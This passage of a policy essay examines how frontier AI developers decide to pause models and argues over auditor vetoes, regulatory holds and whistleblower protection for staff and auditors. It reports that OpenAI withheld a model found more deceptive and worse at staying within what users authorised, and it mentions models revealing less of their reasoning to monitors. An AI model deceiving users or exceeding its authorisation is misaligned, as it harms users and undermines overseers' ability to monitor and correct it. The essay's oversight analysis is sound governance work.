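OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which followed on 18 November, extends the approach beyond training. A model goes through three stages and needs a safety review before entering the next one. In the research stage, it works in isolated environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, so the company relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment and the controls around it. In the last stage, outside users get access. OpenAI has also built a central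 control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

An internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and the foundation's safety and security committee, which can delay releases, oversees them. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up models on other occasions. He said the company had not resisted. But Not For Private Gain, which reports this testimony, found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff. Part-time directors without staff depend heavily on management for information, and an auditor's report could give them another source.

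OpenAI has also stopped a release because of its own tests. In late September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and worse at staying within what users had authorised, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. OpenAI gave up relatively little by withholding it, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to stop further development once a model reaches critical capabilities in certain areas, but the law does little to hold it to that commitment. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and Not For Private Gain points out that this document omits the commitment. California could fine OpenAI for violating the Frontier Governance Framework, but probably not for continuing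 to develop a model when the Preparedness Framework would require it to stop.

### What Anthropic has promised about pausing

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires more safeguards as models reach certain thresholds of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Early versions also committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that commitment from the third version, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would lead AI development. The new version relied more on regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

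In its reviews of those reports, METR can tell the public that an argument is weak, but Anthropic decides what to do about it. As thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for SB 53. California may therefore find it hard to enforce a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic can still choose to delay its own development. It has moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. The delay gives staff time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He has also written that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That promise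 depends on Anthropic's own judgment, so an auditor who reached that conclusion first would still have to persuade the company.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to take some of these decisions away from companies. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists five rules:

1. Companies would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them.
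2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, because it would slow the process by which AI speeds up its own development. A qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety research. The wait has a practical advantage over a veto because nobody has to prove that a particular model is dangerous. An inspector would mostly compare dates with computing records, though a company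 might still argue that its new model was not much more capable than the last.

A few hours later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit, under which companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a set level of capability. The levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders cannot check the perplexity figures that OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Someone outside the company has to be able to measure any number used to decide whether the company may continue.

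Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made the same complaint more fully, arguing that incumbents would write rules suited to companies with large legal teams and keep everyone else out.

This concern has some merit, because Anthropic already publishes risk reports and hosts evaluators, so the new duties would cost it less than they would cost a rival starting from nothing. But the plan targets frontier models, which most start-ups do not train. Amodei also opposes broad limits on state laws and wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have followed the new rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely seek broad limits on state laws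 and protection from liability when it follows the rules.

Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat whose bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligent AI, replied that Congress must outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). An auditor's veto would fall between these positions because it would stop particular models and let others continue.

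### The case for a veto

The main argument for a veto is that companies under competitive pressure can ignore advice. OpenAI says that its pause put it at a disadvantage and that it could not tell whether other developers applied comparable standards. Every developer might be willing to fix a problem before continuing if it knew that its rivals would have to do the same. If auditors could stop any developer on the same grounds, being cautious would put each company at less of a disadvantage.

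In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses some of its work. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work, and they resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of all participating companies, which have agreed in advance to pause if any model fails. This gives the auditor great power but little discretion over what follows a failed test.

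A veto also acts before the release, while a fine in Illinois might come months afterward. Zvi Mowshowitz supports Amodei's call for independent audits but worries that they will be too weak. He doubts that anyone could write a rule for risk reports that a developer such as xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. The rule would at least be harder to game if an unconvincing report stopped the launch.

Giving an outside auditor the power to stop a training run would be a smaller step than it first appears, because under OpenAI's guidelines one dissenting manager should already be able to do so. The managers all work for the company, however, and some are responsible for finishing the run.

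### The case against a veto

A government official who blocks a model is bound by laws that courts can enforce and works for politicians whom voters can replace. METR answers to its own board and, less directly, to its donors. If METR wrongly stopped a useful model, the people who lost the benefit would have no obvious way to hold it responsible.

The tests are also too unreliable for many of the decisions a veto would involve. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous enough to stop, and that the auditor's tests catch 80% of them but wrongly fail 10% of the rest. The auditor would veto 114 models, 98 of which would be safe enough to release. The veto could still be worthwhile, because it would needlessly delay about six models for each dangerous one it stopped. But the delayed companies would have a fair complaint, and after enough false alarms legislators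 might take the veto away.

Whether an auditor would stop development depends largely on who has the burden of proof. In October METR found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, but still thought that the risk was low. METR might have had to stop Anthropic if developers had to prove that their models were safe, but would have let it continue if auditors had to prove danger. A legislature would have to choose between these rules, since technical knowledge alone can't determine how much risk the public should accept.

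A veto would also give companies more reason to influence the auditor. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Larkfield earned $10 billion a year and a tenth of that depended on its new model, a six-week delay would cost it about $115 million. Larkfield could afford to spend heavily to find a more lenient auditor or hire away a strict one. Its rivals might also interfere, because a developer with a stake in Larkfield's auditor could profit from a veto.

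Such a power failed in the case of PIP, a French company that needed certification from TÜV Rheinland to sell its breast implants in the EU. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV's inspectors, who announced their visits in advance. French health officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. TÜV could have stopped the sales, but it did not discover the fraud. Larkfield's auditor, too, could make little use of a veto without access to the records that managers might hide.

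### Letting a regulator decide on the auditor's evidence

The auditor could instead establish the facts and leave the decision to a regulator. Amodei's plan mostly works this way, since licensed testers could supply the evidence and the government would hold the power to block a model. There is less to gain from pressuring an auditor who only reports facts than one with a veto, and a company that disagrees with the decision can challenge the regulator in court.

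Le Pogam's other objection is that the regulator is this design's single point of failure. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but offers nothing on aligning the officials who would control it. The US government's testing centre was told to stop publishing its research, which shows that political appointees can restrict even a technical body. A regulator might also block one company's model as a favour to another. Publishing the auditor's finding alongside the official decision would make this harder, because readers could see when the two differed.

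Courts could also stop development. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Such an order would let those third parties decide when work resumed. But the judge would have to decide who was qualified to approve the guardrails and by what standard, and a specialist regulator would be better at both.

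A developer may launch a model before regulators finish reviewing an auditor's finding. A law could therefore let a few kinds of finding trigger a short automatic hold of, say, ten working days. These should be facts that another person can check: the company skipped a test that its framework promised, a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, or a monitoring system did not work. A judgment that the remaining risk is too high would go to the regulator without a hold, because competent auditors could disagree about it.

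The regulator would have to confirm or lift the hold in writing before the hold expired. If the regulator did neither, the company could go ahead with the release, and the public would know that officials had not acted on the finding. After a serious accident, however, the company should not be able to restart unless the regulator approves. OpenAI would have needed written permission to resume training in October, much as a reactor operator does after exceeding a safety limit, and an outside auditor would have checked the repairs first.

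At Larkfield, a finding reported on 1 June would hold the release until 15 June. The launch is planned for 22 June, so the hold would not delay it if the regulator decided that the auditor was wrong. If Larkfield delivered its test logs late and the auditor found the failed test only on 21 June, the same hold would delay the launch by about two weeks. Larkfield's managers would therefore have a commercial reason to give her the logs early.

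## Protection of staff and auditors from retaliation

Even if Larkfield's managers handed over every log on time, the auditor might have more than she could read. An engineer who ran the bioweapon tests could quickly tell her which log to open. Staff also know things that nobody wrote down, such as whether a colleague kept rerunning a test until the model passed.

Investigators can miss important information if staff have no safe way to reach them. In March 2024, an outside inquiry cleared the way for Sam Altman to rejoin OpenAI's board. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, the Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators relevant information.

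A company can also weaken an audit by punishing people who talk to the auditor. In an invented example, ten Larkfield engineers know that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, and each independently has a 20% chance of telling the auditor. She then has about an 89% chance of hearing about it. If Larkfield fires another engineer for talking to her, and each of the ten becomes only 2% likely to speak, her chance falls to about 18%. The firing doesn't change her contract, access or right to publish, and she may never notice that staff have become less willing to talk to her.

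The firing could have this effect even if the engineer deserved it, as long as colleagues believed the engineer was fired for talking to the auditor.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, about a week before they published an open letter on 8 October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

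The dismissals followed a leak to The Information, which reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

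OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", the Associated Press reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI also said it had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, but did not say what it was.

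The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that the company told him, only orally and without details, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

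| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Did safety advocacy play a part? | No | Korbak and Balesni believe it was the reason |
| Did they mishandle secrets? | Yes | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
| Was using the messaging app Signal acceptable? | It was not an approved channel, but this was not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice |
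| Did Wang's access to an executive's email matter? | The access itself was not a problem | Wang says the company gave it as the reason, though she had asked to lose the access almost a year earlier |

The parties agree that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with the outside investigators, and that he used Signal as well as OpenAI's internal Slack to talk to Greenblatt. The company also says it agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include keeping its promise to embed outside auditors.

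The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and publishing its evidence might reveal more of the secret. But it could still have given the three a private written explanation, which they say they never received.

The lack of an explanation is bad for audits whoever is right, because other employees can't tell which conversation led to Korbak's firing. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it publicly. In a letter quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, so that "no one has to guess". Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, according to Constantin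 (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*.

According to thezvi, all three researchers saw OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. The dismissals make the limits on Apollo's contact with staff more serious, because an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list can't raise a concern privately. Employees on the list have permission to talk, but Korbak was an approved contact, and by his account OpenAI fired him over how he did that job.

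### What the whistleblower laws cover

SB 53 is California's main whistleblower protection written for frontier AI staff. Illinois copied much of it, and the Illinois version takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audit duty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Both laws protect a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the state's AI safety law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Illinois adds its emergency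 management agency, but neither law lists private auditors as recipients.

Other employees in California can also report violations of SB 53 to the government under the state's general whistleblower law, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. But they have no equivalent protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Contractors, whom developers often use for safety testing, generally have no protection. Even a covered employee must judge whether a danger is large enough to count as a catastrophic risk, which LawAI thinks could discourage people from reporting risks that are hard to quantify.

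California law makes retaliation fairly risky for a company if the employee sues. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for a legitimate reason. A judge can temporarily block the punishment, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other staff. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000, but a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes, so the court rules are a stronger deterrent.

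The whistleblower section of the Illinois Act has no such rules on proof or temporary orders. The Act's list of fines also omits retaliation, and the Act gives employees no right to sue. However, the Illinois General Assembly amended the state's older Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing, in good faith, any violation of the AI law. Employees can sue under the older Act, and the attorney general can also enforce it, according to National Law Review.

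If the three former OpenAI researchers sued under SB 53, their conversations with METR would probably not help them much, because METR is not on the law's list of recipients for protected disclosures. Warnings they gave inside the company would help more. Balesni says he discussed his proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible with a board member and a senior executive. He would still have to show that he was reporting a danger serious enough for SB 53 to cover, and that his warning contributed to his dismissal.

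### An engineer shows the auditor a memo

Larkfield's contract with its auditor covers only released models. In 2028, an engineer on the team that tests models for bioweapon risks shows the auditor a memo about a stronger internal model. The model had crossed the threshold in Larkfield's safety framework, and staff kept using it without the promised safeguards. Larkfield fires the engineer for disclosing a confidential document outside the agreed scope.

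The engineer is a covered employee, and he reasonably believes that the memo shows a violation. His protection therefore depends mainly on whom he told.

| Recipient of the memo | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general or federal authority | Protected | Protected |
| His manager | Protected | Protected |
| Outside auditor | Not on the list | Possibly protected |
| Journalist | Not on the list | Doubtful |

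His best argument in Illinois is the sentence added to the older Whistleblower Act, because it doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. Read literally, it would protect him for telling the auditor, but also for telling a journalist or a rival company. A judge might read it more narrowly if they thought the legislature could not have meant to protect disclosures to journalists or rivals.

The older Act also protects disclosures to a "supervisor in an organization that has a contractual relationship with the employer". A lead auditor might qualify, because her firm has a contract with Larkfield. But the sentence continues "who makes the employer aware of the disclosure", which suggests that she would have to tell Larkfield about it, and that would do little to protect a confidential source. An engineer who works in San Francisco also might not be able to use Illinois law.

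The Illinois audit has to cover internal use regardless of the contract's terms, so Larkfield should probably have given the auditor the memo anyway. That helps the employee a little, but the auditor's right to see the memo does not expressly permit an employee to bypass his managers.

Sending the memo to the attorney general first would be safer. Federal trade secrets law also protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But if he then gave the auditor a copy, Larkfield could claim it fired him only for that, and California's rule on proof would let the company try to prove it. Illinois could fix most of this problem by adding auditors who work under the Act to the list of people staff may tell.

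### Lawsuits, lost access and lost funding

The auditor has even less protection than the engineer. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, even if they help with a government investigation. Illinois bars a developer from using a contract to stop covered employees from reporting to the state, but has no matching rule for auditors and lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on them. If the auditor sent the memo to the attorney general, Larkfield might sue her for breach of contract.

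An embedded auditor sued for reporting a violation to the state would have a reasonable defence. The trade secrets exception applies to her too, and a court might refuse to enforce a contract that hid the violation. But a small evaluator could struggle to pay its lawyers long enough to win. In July 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical research about it. A federal judge dismissed the case eight months later, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. The auditor would be in a weaker position than the non-profit if she had signed a contract promising secrecy.

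Companies can also cut off researchers' access. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. It cited users' privacy and invoked its privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, but the commission publicly rejected that explanation.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other researchers proposed a "safe harbour" to protect independent testing of AI models. Developers would promise not to sue people who tested their models in good faith and followed rules for disclosing flaws. They would also promise not to suspend these testers' accounts, and could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or offer a fair appeal against suspension. Some developers already protected people who looked for ordinary security holes, but those policies often did not cover research on a model's harmful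 answers.

Parts of the idea have since spread. The EU's Code of Practice commits signatories to give some outside evaluators free access to their models after release. Signatories may not retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators over their findings if the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing personal data. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. The United States still has no general law requiring such a safe harbour.

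These promises suit a researcher with an ordinary account better than an embedded auditor. A developer can't easily suspend every account a determined researcher might open, but it can decline to invite an auditor back, and it may not have to give a reason. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of its assessors' teams, so it could also accept an organisation but reject the researcher who wrote that organisation's harshest report. There is no sign that OpenAI has done this. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies not to retaliate, but a contract would be needed to limit refusals to stated grounds, such as a proven security breach.

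Prepaid fees would protect the money an auditor receives from the developer, but not her donations. If she loses access after a critical report, she may also lose donors who were funding work that required it.

### Letting staff speak without leaking secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about private conversations with outsiders. A single message could give a rival a model design that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and if the message disappears, the company can't tell what the rival learned. According to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed a 2024 open letter calling for more openness agreed that companies should protect trade secrets, but asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators.

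Clear permission to speak to auditors would prevent some disputes. An engineer at Anthropic can check the company's list of excluded subjects, such as model architecture, before speaking to METR. But such a list would not have solved the problem at OpenAI, where the researchers were worried about new architectures that could make models harder to monitor. Staff need someone they can tell about an excluded subject. The independent expert who settles redaction disputes could hear the concern and tell the auditor what risk to investigate, without describing the design.

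An internal hotline is a weaker substitute. California and Illinois both require large developers to offer covered employees an anonymous hotline and to report its results to officers and directors every quarter. LawAI warns that companies can probably identify who used it, and that California's SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying to do so.

The auditor could hide her sources better by interviewing 30 employees chosen at random along with anyone who asked to speak. Managers would then learn little from seeing an engineer enter her office. Her notes would need protection too, especially if she works on a company laptop. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argue that outside evaluation needs "mutual privacy", which protects the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's. Their example is a set of test questions that the developer must not see in advance, but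 the same reasoning applies to the names of employees who talk to the auditor.

For written messages, Larkfield could approve an encrypted channel whose records its managers can't read. The independent expert would hold the key and could open particular messages if the company showed evidence of a leak. Staff would have less reason to use disappearing messages, and Larkfield could still investigate leaks.

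The EU's whistleblower directive offers another route. It lets a company appoint an outside firm, such as an auditor, to run its internal reporting channel, and it also protects contractors and suppliers' staff. An employee who used that channel to tell the auditor about a breach of the AI Act would be making an internal report, which the directive protects. Larkfield could adopt the same arrangement in America, though a court might not treat the auditor as part of the company's "internal process". Running the channel should be part of the audit, because a separate contract would give the auditor another fee to lose.

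The company would still need to be able to fire someone who really had sold its secrets. Before dismissing anyone who had recently spoken to the auditor, it could give the independent expert its evidence and give the employee its reasons in writing. The expert would tell other staff only whether the company had fired the person for talking to the auditor within the rules. At OpenAI, such a finding could have reassured employees, or confirmed their fears, without revealing anything about Astra's design.
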